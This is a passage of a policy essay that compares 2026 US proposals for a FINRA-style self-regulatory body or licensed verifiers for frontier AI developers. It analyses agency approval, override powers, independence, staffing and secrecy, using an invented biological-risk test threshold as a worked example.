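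That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but a government agency could also bind every lab equally. Thomas gives more familiar reasons for letting the industry write the rules: the labs have the relevant knowledge, and a private body can pay market salaries and change its rules faster than Congress or the courts.

In the April version, Congress would create a new supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's SRO. Each member firm would get a board seat, alongside agency-approved independent directors. Major rules would need the agency's approval, but small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, as many of FINRA's do. For example, if a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological-weapons risk, the developer would have to run further tests before release. The Forum could fine a developer that skipped these tests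 and suspend its model.

Thomas expected the AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, against FINRA's 3,000 or more. He conceded that a small membership concentrates power, but thought it would also make the firms easier to watch, since Bernard Madoff had been able to hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. This is only partly reassuring, because FINRA inspected Madoff's firm regularly and still missed the fraud.

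### Three company papers in June

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026, and only Google's included a private rule-writer.

OpenAI released its proposal on June 2, 2026, a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In its proposal, which has the same title, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. It wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. CAISI would write standards for outside assessors, certify the assessors, and test the most capable models before release.

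CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If it missed its testing deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This resembles the default approval of FINRA's rules, but the default matters less for CAISI, which had no power to stop a release.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first, a frontier model would be one whose training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. The FARO or NIST would then replace that measure with one based on a model's capabilities.

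The FARO would start with procedural requirements. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and outside auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The auditors would report confidentially to the FARO after giving the developer a chance to address their findings. Once the FARO had technical standards, developers might have to submit their models for testing against them. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), Google's president of global affairs called the audits "voluntary", so there is some doubt about how soon Google would accept compulsory ones.

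Google cited both NERC and FINRA as precedents and linked to Thomas's April article. Google described such bodies as subject to a government agency's "ultimate veto", which matches FERC's power over NERC but omits the SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules. It also listed the American Medical Association as a precedent, but the association is a poor fit because doctors need not join it and state boards license them. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors without choosing one. It wanted both independent directors and industry representatives on the board but did not set a ratio.

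Anthropic (2026) proposed putting a government agency in charge. The proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would write its own safety framework and hire at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, government could rate the evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones to developers at random.

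These evaluators would not write rules, but their judgment could determine what the government may do. Under one safeguard that Anthropic offers against overreach, the agency could act only if the required reports were missing, the evaluation was poor, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. If a competent evaluator wrongly cleared a dangerous model, the agency could therefore have no grounds to block it.

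### Hassabis's essay and the Treasury plan

By July, the federal government was regulating AI models case by case. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed one of its own models at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a national standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Industry would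 provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

The body would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier", and so which companies it regulates. Hassabis suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. He did not mention the antitrust exemption that this would probably need. He wanted federal oversight but did not name an agency or say whether that agency would approve the body's standards.

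Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. Jack Clark, who with Hadfield had proposed licensed regulators six years earlier, called it "excellent".

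Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the chief executives' proposals, which still differed on who should have final authority. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from the first day. Altman used the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model and proposed a US-led forum to certify countries as well as companies.

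Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The story, which also ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, with Wall Street and AI companies jointly setting safety standards. Banks worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the plan would have given a voice to one group exposed to AI's risks, though banks are far from the weakest such group. It was unclear how the regulator would raise money, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

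Congress gave FERC explicit legal authority to delegate powers to NERC and oversee it, and gave the FTC a similar role for horseracing. Kahn was therefore wrong to write that only the SEC has such authority over SROs, though that would explain choosing the SEC. The SEC does have the most experience overseeing SROs, but it has no comparable expertise in testing an AI model for dangerous biological knowledge.

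### Thomas's July design

On July 30, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) filled in many of the missing details and dropped several of the April ideas. It is the most complete design among these proposals.

**Membership.** Any developer with a model trained on 10²⁶ or more operations would have to join the self-regulatory organization (SRO). The supervising agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability, because existing members could set the threshold to suit themselves if the SRO controlled it. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote or hold board seats. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign developer's model until the SRO had certified it. For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the agency would write the rules itself and keep a register of approved versions.

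**The supervising agency.** Thomas would turn part of CAISI into a full regulator. It would stay in the Commerce Department but be separate from NIST, which does not regulate. He admitted that Commerce tends to favor industry. CAISI would also start from a weak position because its director had resigned that month after about three months in the job, according to Kahn.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, although each founding company might hold its own seat at first. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wanted this protection because presidents can now fire the heads of most independent agencies. The agency would therefore be unable to remove governors for cause, as the SEC can remove FINRA's directors. Judge Duncan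 counted that SEC power in FINRA's favor.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The agency could veto the chosen candidate but would not have to confirm anyone, although Thomas also lists confirming the board among the agency's functions. For the first board, Congress would either name the independent governors or set up a selection committee of industry, agency, civil-society and political representatives.

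FINRA's whole board appoints its public governors, so Thomas's double vote would better protect the independent side, but it would also give industry a veto. On a board with ten industry seats and twelve independent seats, with one independent seat vacant, a candidate would need six of the ten industry votes and six of the eleven remaining independent votes. Five industry governors could therefore block anyone. If they kept doing so until three independent seats were empty, industry would have a majority of ten to nine. Thomas did not provide for such a deadlock. Congress could prevent it by letting governors stay until someone replaces them.

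Thomas cited FINRA's board as an example of an independent majority, counting 12 public and 10 industry governors. Three months later, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones.

Thomas worried that an SRO would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. He proposed giving the agency both FERC's power to order a standard and the SEC's power to write one. The agency could request a rule on a particular subject, which would start a statutory deadline. If the SRO missed the deadline or submitted an inadequate rule, the agency could impose its own.

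The agency would also have to approve every new rule. The April proposal would have allowed minor changes to take effect immediately, but Thomas now read the private nondelegation doctrine as forbidding any rule without government approval. The new design is less vulnerable to legal challenge, but changing the rules would take longer, especially if routine changes to tests count as rules.

Thomas expected courts to want the agency to have the power to edit as well, but feared that a political agency would use it to take over the drafting. He therefore wanted to limit its edits to subjects that the statute assigns to the SRO. The agency would have to take public comments on its requests and give reasons for its decisions, and courts could settle disputes. He did not say how long the deadlines should be, what would happen if the agency never ruled on a proposal, or what test it should apply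 when approving one. An AI agency would be much weaker under the SEC's test than under FERC's broader one.

**Enforcement.** The SRO's inspectors would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models used only inside a company would have to pass safety tests. Most disputes would end in a settlement aimed at fixing the problem. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then the agency, then a federal court. The agency could also bring its own cases, probably focusing on serious ones that called for large fines or a model's suspension.

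Thomas estimated that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. The SRO's money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by statute, so no AI developer could threaten to withhold its share. The SRO would draft its own budget and the agency would approve it, as FERC does with NERC's. Each developer would name a safety officer to a joint committee that could take warnings directly to the board.

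Only Congress could make such a body's rules binding. Thomas suggested that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and the agreement would be exempt from antitrust law. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them.

### A standards body without a supervisor

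OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei called for joint testing and auditing on September 12, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and said the idea came from Hassabis. Other AI companies were less enthusiastic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had just accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel", The Straits Times reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

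By late September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but no government supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarized reporting by The Information that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided how it would enforce these requirements.

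The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29 it announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's (2026) *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

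Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the document as a path toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that other questions remained open. One is what standards the auditors would use, since the Joint Commitment does not yet have an equivalent of FINRA's SEC-approved rulebook.

### The plans side by side

"Not stated" marks a point that the plan, or the published account of it, leaves open.

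| Plan | Who must take part | Board | Supervising agency | Agency approval of rules | Agency override | Enforcement | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPA, 2024 | AI developers | Not stated | A competent agency, new or existing | As for NERC | Not stated | Private body | Not stated |
| Thomas, April 2026 | Developers above set thresholds | One seat per firm, plus independents | New agency | Major rules only | Final say, details not stated | Private body, with appeals to the agency | Fees from labs |
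| OpenAI, June 2026 | Large developers | No private body | CAISI | CAISI writes standards | Not needed | Penalties, enforcer not stated | Congress |
| Google, June 2026 | Frontier developers | Independents and industry, ratio not stated | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | Veto | Not stated | FARO, penalties not stated | Industry |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Large developers | No private body | Unnamed agency | Developers write their own frameworks | Agency may make some rules | Agency, possibly through courts | Government or pooled money for evaluators |
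| Hassabis, July 2026 | Volunteers, later all frontier developers | Includes independent experts and open-source members | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Loss of US market access, later | Mostly industry |
| Bessent plan, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | SEC | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Thomas, July 2026 | Developers at 10²⁶ operations | Independent majority of two or three | Rebuilt CAISI | Every rule | Yes, within limits | Private body and agency | Charge on computing providers |
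| Companies' Authority, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | None | None | None | Not stated | Not stated |

Only Thomas's July design explains how the agency could replace a private rule. The veto Google proposed would give an AI agency roughly the authority FERC has over NERC. The plans with the most powerful backers, Hassabis's and Bessent's, were among the vaguest about the agency's role, which probably helped them attract support from people who would disagree about the details.

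### Where matters stood in December 2026

The federal version of FINRA for AI appears to have stalled. The draft order that failed in September was probably a version of the Bessent plan, and the administration then settled for the Joint Commitment. The three companies hoped to launch their Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so their target date had not passed in early December. No federal law would require a developer to join it or follow its standards.

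Trump still opposed federal AI legislation in September, according to Duball. Supporters hoped the November elections would change the balance in Congress. A week before the vote, Alexis (2026) reported in *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms* that surveys showed majorities in both parties favoring stricter regulation. Safety advocates thought a Democratic victory would improve the odds of a law.

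Three major proposals were before Congress by December 4, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

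The main bills would give none of those powers to a private body, so they are closer to Amodei's aviation model than to FINRA. Private organizations could still have a role under the third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Its July version would have required the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so if the verifiers remain, they may have to decide much of what counts as safe themselves.

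## Would approval and override make AI verifiers legitimate?

If Congress authorized private AI verifiers, it could also give a federal agency the power to approve their safety standards before they bind developers and to rewrite any standard it thought too weak. These powers would close the main gap in the 2026 plans. They would do a lot to make the verifiers accountable but much less to make them independent of the companies they check. Neither power would help much if the agency had no staff who could judge a technical standard.

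### Authority from an elected legislature

An agency can approve or override private rules only if a statute authorizes it to, so verifiers under such an agency would pass this test almost by definition. A statute can also limit the private body's authority. Section 15A bars FINRA from fixing commissions, and section 215 excludes local distribution lines from NERC's authority. An AI law could limit verifiers to a few named dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

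Congress might authorize the verifiers without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Most people can recognize a power grid failure, but a law against "unreasonable catastrophic risk" would leave the verifiers to define "unreasonable" in their drafts. However, Congress often leaves such judgments to officials, and FERC's own test of whether a standard is "in the public interest" is no more exact. The agency overseeing the verifiers could publish the level of risk it will accept before any of them starts drafting. Verifiers would then have to show that their tests achieve that level.

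Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expect the public to distrust a body with a narrow mandate, one that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. With such a mandate, other laws would have to cover those subjects. Steele (2026), a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, takes roughly this position in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. Steele accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation but not all of it.

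The effect on state law therefore matters. Thomas presents an SRO as a political bargain in which safety advocates get binding rules and companies get uniform ones, perhaps in place of state laws. If Congress struck that bargain, privately drafted standards could displace laws passed by elected state legislatures. The verifiers would still have statutory authority, but the public would have lost some control over AI.

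### A final decision by an accountable official

Approval makes a public official answerable for every standard. Override adds to that accountability, because an official who can rewrite a weak standard cannot excuse it by saying that the verifier offered nothing better. FERC's commissioners can use that excuse for NERC's standards because they cannot rewrite them.

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, sent Senate leaders a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They want Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory standards. FERC-style approval would not satisfy them, since the government could refuse a standard but not set one. An SEC-style override comes closer to what they want, and an independent verifier would at least not be an AI company. The signatories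 could still object that an agency that hardly ever uses its override is not setting the standards, and Thomas concedes that the SEC rarely edits SRO rules.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, has the opposite worry: because the president can now fire the heads of nearly all federal agencies, every proposed AI regulator would ultimately be under an official who works for the White House. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers the way accountants write international standards. Professional bodies set up a committee for this in 1973 and ran it as a club for decades. The SEC would not recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standards board became separate from the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto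 board appointments, but not the standards.

This protects experts from political pressure, and it guarantees independence better than anything in FINRA's by-laws. But if such a board's AI standards bound developers directly, no official would have approved them. In accounting, governments decide whether to require the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions do, though the United States does not. An AI board would also need a government to require its standards, so they would again depend on an official's approval.

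It seems better to constrain that official with safeguards like those Thomas proposed in July, including court review and a duty to give reasons. These safeguards wouldn't stop a president who wanted lax standards, but they would at least force the president's appointee to approve them openly.

### Independence from AI developers

Approval and override do least for a verifier's independence. An agency that reviews a captured verifier's work can catch some of the results, as FERC did with many of NERC's first standards. But the agency sees only what the verifier submits, with supporting evidence the verifier chose.

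Nguyen and colleagues share Weil's worry that AI evaluators could fail as the credit-rating agencies did. They also mention "composition drift", in which a board's public members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities. Granting FINRA's request for an industry-led board would have a similar effect all at once.

Thomas answers that every form of regulation risks capture, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. An SRO would move that influence into a formal process where government and outsiders also have a role. He adds in his July design that developers want their rivals scrutinized. Any given rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one should favor enforcing it.

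The argument about lobbying is only partly right, because companies could lobby the SRO, the agency and Congress at the same time. The argument about rivalry holds when a rule hurts one developer and spares another, but not when all developers would gain from leniency. For example, every developer could release models sooner if the threshold for extra safety checks were higher. Nasdaq's dealers were also rivals, yet for years they avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar because wide spreads benefited them all.

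Independence therefore needs separate rules. Nguyen and colleagues would separate the people who define "safe" from those who run the tests, and would pay for the definitions entirely with money from outside the industry. AI companies could still fund shared testing equipment. This plan is stricter than Thomas's charge on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to AI developers and other customers. It is also harder to finance, since someone has to raise the outside money every year.

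### A voice for people at risk

Under either federal system, anyone can comment on a proposed rule before the agency decides. An agency that uses an SEC-style override must also publish the text of the override and hear objections. Verifiers in Ball's scheme would have much weaker obligations to the public.

But people can be allowed to comment without having influence. The SEC's order on underwriters' pay cited two letters, both from industry associations. In *Fear Itself*, Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), who runs the Roosevelt Institute, goes beyond comment rights and calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

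AI safety does have organized advocates, as the September letter shows, and they would surely comment on a verifier's first biological-risk standard, but they might not notice its fifth revision. One remedy would be a right to petition the agency. If a group of biologists thought a threshold was too high, they could file a petition, and the agency would have to answer by a fixed date. The override makes this right more useful because the agency could grant the petition itself, while FERC could only order NERC to address it.

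### Reasons and review by a court

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions an earlier Examiner article, published before the Trump administration took an interest in a FINRA for AI, that called for abolishing SROs as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Agency approval opens part of an SRO's rulemaking to outside scrutiny, because the agency must explain in public why it accepted a rule, and a court can send the decision back if the explanation is poor.

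The weakness is double deference, in which the agency trusts the verifier and the court trusts the agency. Congress could reduce this deference by requiring the agency to check the verifier's evidence itself and describe what it did. A judge would then have to decide only whether the agency had actually checked the evidence, not which threshold is right.

Lawsuits would still tend to push standards toward laxity. A developer has a clear reason to challenge a strict threshold that delays its release. A lax threshold exposes everyone to a small additional risk, so individuals have little reason to sue and may not have the right to. Congress can let public-interest groups bring such cases, within constitutional limits on who may sue, but it probably can't remove the imbalance.

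### A biological-risk threshold under both systems

Some invented numbers show how a biological-risk threshold like the one in Thomas's April plan would fare under each federal system.

A verifier has a test of 200 questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. It proposes that any model scoring 60 percent or more must go through extra checks before release. In these checks, experts would try to get past the model's safeguards, and a trial would measure whether the model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks. The agency's scientists would prefer a threshold of 50 percent.

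| | SEC-style system | FERC-style system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 45 to 90 days from publication, or 180 to 240 if the agency opens proceedings | No deadline |
| If the agency does nothing | The rule takes effect | The rule never takes effect |
| Can the agency stop the 60 percent rule? | Only if it cannot find the rule consistent with the statute | Yes, if the rule is not in the public interest |
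| Can it change 60 to 50? | Yes, through a separate override | No, but it can order the verifier to address the problem |
| Can it force a rule if the verifier proposes none? | Yes, by writing one | Yes, by ordering the verifier to write one |

A broadly worded statute might allow a threshold of either 50 or 60, in which case the SEC-style agency would have to approve 60 even if it preferred 50. It could then start an override, but it would have to publish the new text, take comments, hold a hearing and explain its decision, with no deadline for finishing. In the meantime, developers could release models that scored between 50 and 60 without the extra checks.

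The FERC-style agency has more freedom to reject the rule, although it must give due weight to the verifier's expertise. But if this is the first such rule, a remand leaves no threshold in place. The agency would probably do what FERC usually does, which is to approve the weak version and order a better one. The verifier would write that version too, and might propose a threshold of 58.

Congress could avoid both problems by giving an AI agency FERC's broader test for approval and the SEC's power to edit rules, with a deadline for using each.

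Either system could be slow. A 240-day review would last longer than two of the quarterly test-update cycles Hassabis wants. NERC's data-center standards took eight months just to reach FERC, and that was exceptionally fast. The Washington Examiner defends a FINRA for AI partly because frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking, but a private draft that needs federal approval is subject to federal delays too. Frazier thinks this difficulty is built into the model, because loosening government control lets a private body exercise public power without enough accountability, while tightening it brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

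A verifier might try to save time by calling a new threshold a routine update. Under the SEC's procedure for immediate effectiveness, it could raise the threshold from 60 to 70 on the day it filed, and the agency would have 60 days to suspend the change. A developer could release a model during that time, and if it published the weights, nobody could get them back. A looser safety threshold shouldn't take effect this way, even though changes to brokers' fees can without much danger.

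The agency could instead approve a method for setting the threshold. The rule might set it at the score where a model's help raises novices' success on a harmless laboratory task by a fixed amount. When the verifier replaced its questions, it would rerun the trial and recalculate the score. The recalculation would be close to the arithmetic the Supreme Court accepted in the telephone-fund case, and the agency could check it in days. Choosing the laboratory task would still involve judgment, so a change of task should go through full approval.

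### What the agency would have to know

The agency needs the least knowledge to order a rule. It only has to notice that models are getting better at laboratory work and that no standard covers the subject. To reject the 60 percent threshold, it has to find a serious weakness in the verifier's evidence. To impose a 50 percent threshold instead, it needs its own evidence, which must be strong enough to hold up in court if a developer sues.

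A clause about retakes could badly weaken the rule even if the agency got the threshold it wanted. Suppose a model would answer 63 percent of all questions of this kind correctly. On a random set of 200, its score would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points (the square root of 0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 200), so it would have about a 17 percent chance of scoring below 60 percent and avoiding the extra checks. If the developer could test the model on three fresh sets of questions and report the lowest score, the chance would rise to about 43 percent.

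Reviewers would also have to ask how well the score measures real danger, since a model can answer questions well without being able to guide a novice through an experiment. They would need to know whether developers had trained their models on the questions, how long the extra checks would delay a release, and perhaps what intelligence agencies know about people trying to make such weapons. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that published results often omit their uncertainty.

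### Does the government have the staff?

Covino's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* makes a technically competent agency a condition of copying NERC. The usual candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But it is poorly equipped to supervise anyone.

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, the whole $10 million would pay for only ten engineers. FINRA's budget, by comparison, is almost as large as the SEC's.

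The center had no permanent leader in November. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and the next lasted a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in.

Its independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

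The center has also stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that the center had been ordered to stop releasing its evaluations of frontier models (Budd 2026). If a future supervising agency withheld its test results, the public couldn't judge whether its officials were right to approve a threshold.

The center would need a different job as well as more money. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to be industry's main point of contact in government and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An office can both promote and regulate an industry, but the two duties will sometimes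 conflict.

The rest of the government may not be able to fill the gap in biology. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on cuts to the White House's biodefense staff. Three experts said the White House had been relying on a few people who came and went, including a junior fellow with no security clearance, a part-time worker from the research organization Rand, and two CIA employees who knew little about the subject. A White House official said the administration was strengthening a policy it had inherited from President Biden, but did not address the staffing changes.

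Private companies already do some of the technical work. In October, through a partnership with the center, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge how risky AI models are in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). This division of labor is sensible as long as someone in government can tell whether the benchmark is good.

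On expertise, Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give a public regulator everything an SRO has, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but in practice it never does. It has repeatedly given those advantages to private bodies instead. This is a strong reason to let a private body write the first draft, but it doesn't help the agency that has to review the draft with staff on government pay. If government lacks the expertise, as Frazier's abstract on Legal Theory Blog argues, that shortage makes private experts attractive but also makes public approval of their work unreliable.

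More funding would help. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July to raise the center's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know what the center would need. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment, FedScoop reported. Congress could also pay for the agency's reviewers from the charge on computing that Thomas would use to fund the SRO, so that the agency's budget would grow with the industry's.

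Frazier would instead divide the work among several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows its subject. A body on biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services, and one on hacking to the federal cybersecurity agency. People who understand laboratories would then review the 60 percent threshold. But the center would still set the minimum standard for all the bodies' evaluations, so Frazier's plan also depends on the center.

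Until the agency has enough staff, what happens when it misses a deadline matters more than its formal powers. Default approval would let weak thresholds become law by accident when the agency is overworked, while default refusal might delay a useful standard for years, as happened with some of NERC's. Congress could make the agency explain any missed deadline in public and let a court order a decision, which would press the agency to act without approving standards by default.

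### A dozen developers instead of 3,000 brokers

Thomas expects a dozen developers to be easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 firms, and he is probably right about inspections. But FINRA can expel a small brokerage without disturbing the market, while suspending one of the largest AI developers could cut off millions of customers. A verifier would therefore hesitate to suspend one, and the agency might hesitate to support the suspension. A dozen companies would also be too few to produce statistics like those on broker misconduct.

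A small group of established companies might also write rules that keep others out. Steele warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas replies that the cost of compliance hardly matters to a company that already spends billions on computing. This is true of most fees and paperwork, but less true of rules that favor one way of doing business, such as a safety check that only a company with full control of its model after release could pass. The agency would need to look for such rules itself, just as FERC judges effects on competition without deferring to NERC.

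### Verifiers that compete for clients

The competing regulators that Hadfield and Clark want would have one advantage over a single FINRA or NERC. An agency that oversees five verifiers, for example, could close one and send its clients to the other four.

But competition among verifiers makes approval harder. Suppose one verifier sets its biological-risk threshold at 50 percent and another at 60 percent. An agency using the SEC's approval test might have to approve both, and a developer whose model scored 55 percent could choose the verifier that would pass it. The agency could use an override to impose one threshold, but it would also have to check that the verifiers applied it equally strictly. Thomas points out that this could mean running its own tests and duplicating the verifiers' work.

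Frazier likes competition among evaluators because it could produce better tests. But he warns that developers would shop for a lenient evaluator, and he wants a common federal minimum. The simplest solution is one government-approved threshold, with verifiers competing on the cost and quality of testing. Developers could then gain little from switching unless a verifier cheated.

### Outsiders on the industry's payroll

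A verifier could keep developers off its board, unlike FINRA, and out of the drafting of standards, unlike NERC. That favors the AI version, at least in theory, but the verifier would also lose some of the knowledge that justifies self-regulation. Thomas makes this complaint about California's SB 813, a bill under which a state commission would license independent verifiers. The bill gives AI companies no direct part in writing standards, so the people who know the models best would be left out of the drafting.

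A verifier can get much of that knowledge by questioning developers and inspecting their models, if the law guarantees access. Nguyen and colleagues note that evaluators now see only what each company agrees to show them, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. A legal right of access would reduce the need to put people from the industry on the drafting team.

Payment is the greater danger, because a developer that pays its verifier could hire a different one next time. A verifier might pass weak work to keep the client, and approval of the written standard would not reveal this. Paying verifiers from a common fund or assigning them at random would address the problem better than an override, because the fault lies in how verifiers apply the standard rather than in its wording.

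### Rules that nobody can publish in full

FINRA and NERC publish their rules, though NERC and FERC keep some violations secret. A verifier could not publish all its test questions, because developers could train models on them and some might help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues add that the results could be valuable to foreign spies, which has never been true of a FINRA inspection. A body with early access to every leading model would be a target for espionage. If it responded by hiding everything, it could become a branch of the intelligence services without their legal safeguards.

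Secrecy makes it harder for the public to comment and for courts to review. It also strengthens the case for agency approval, because officials with security clearances can examine material that outsiders can't. An override would let them fix a flaw without describing it in a public order and waiting for the verifier to respond, though the SEC's current procedure would require them to publish the new text.

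In the biological example, the agency could still publish the threshold, the kind of skill the test measures, the rule on retakes, the error rates and the reasons for choosing 60 instead of 50. Only the questions and the most sensitive results would stay secret. Outside scientists with clearances could examine those and say publicly whether they supported the agency's conclusion. Most people would have to trust those scientists, whereas FINRA's critics can read a proposed rule on brokers for themselves.
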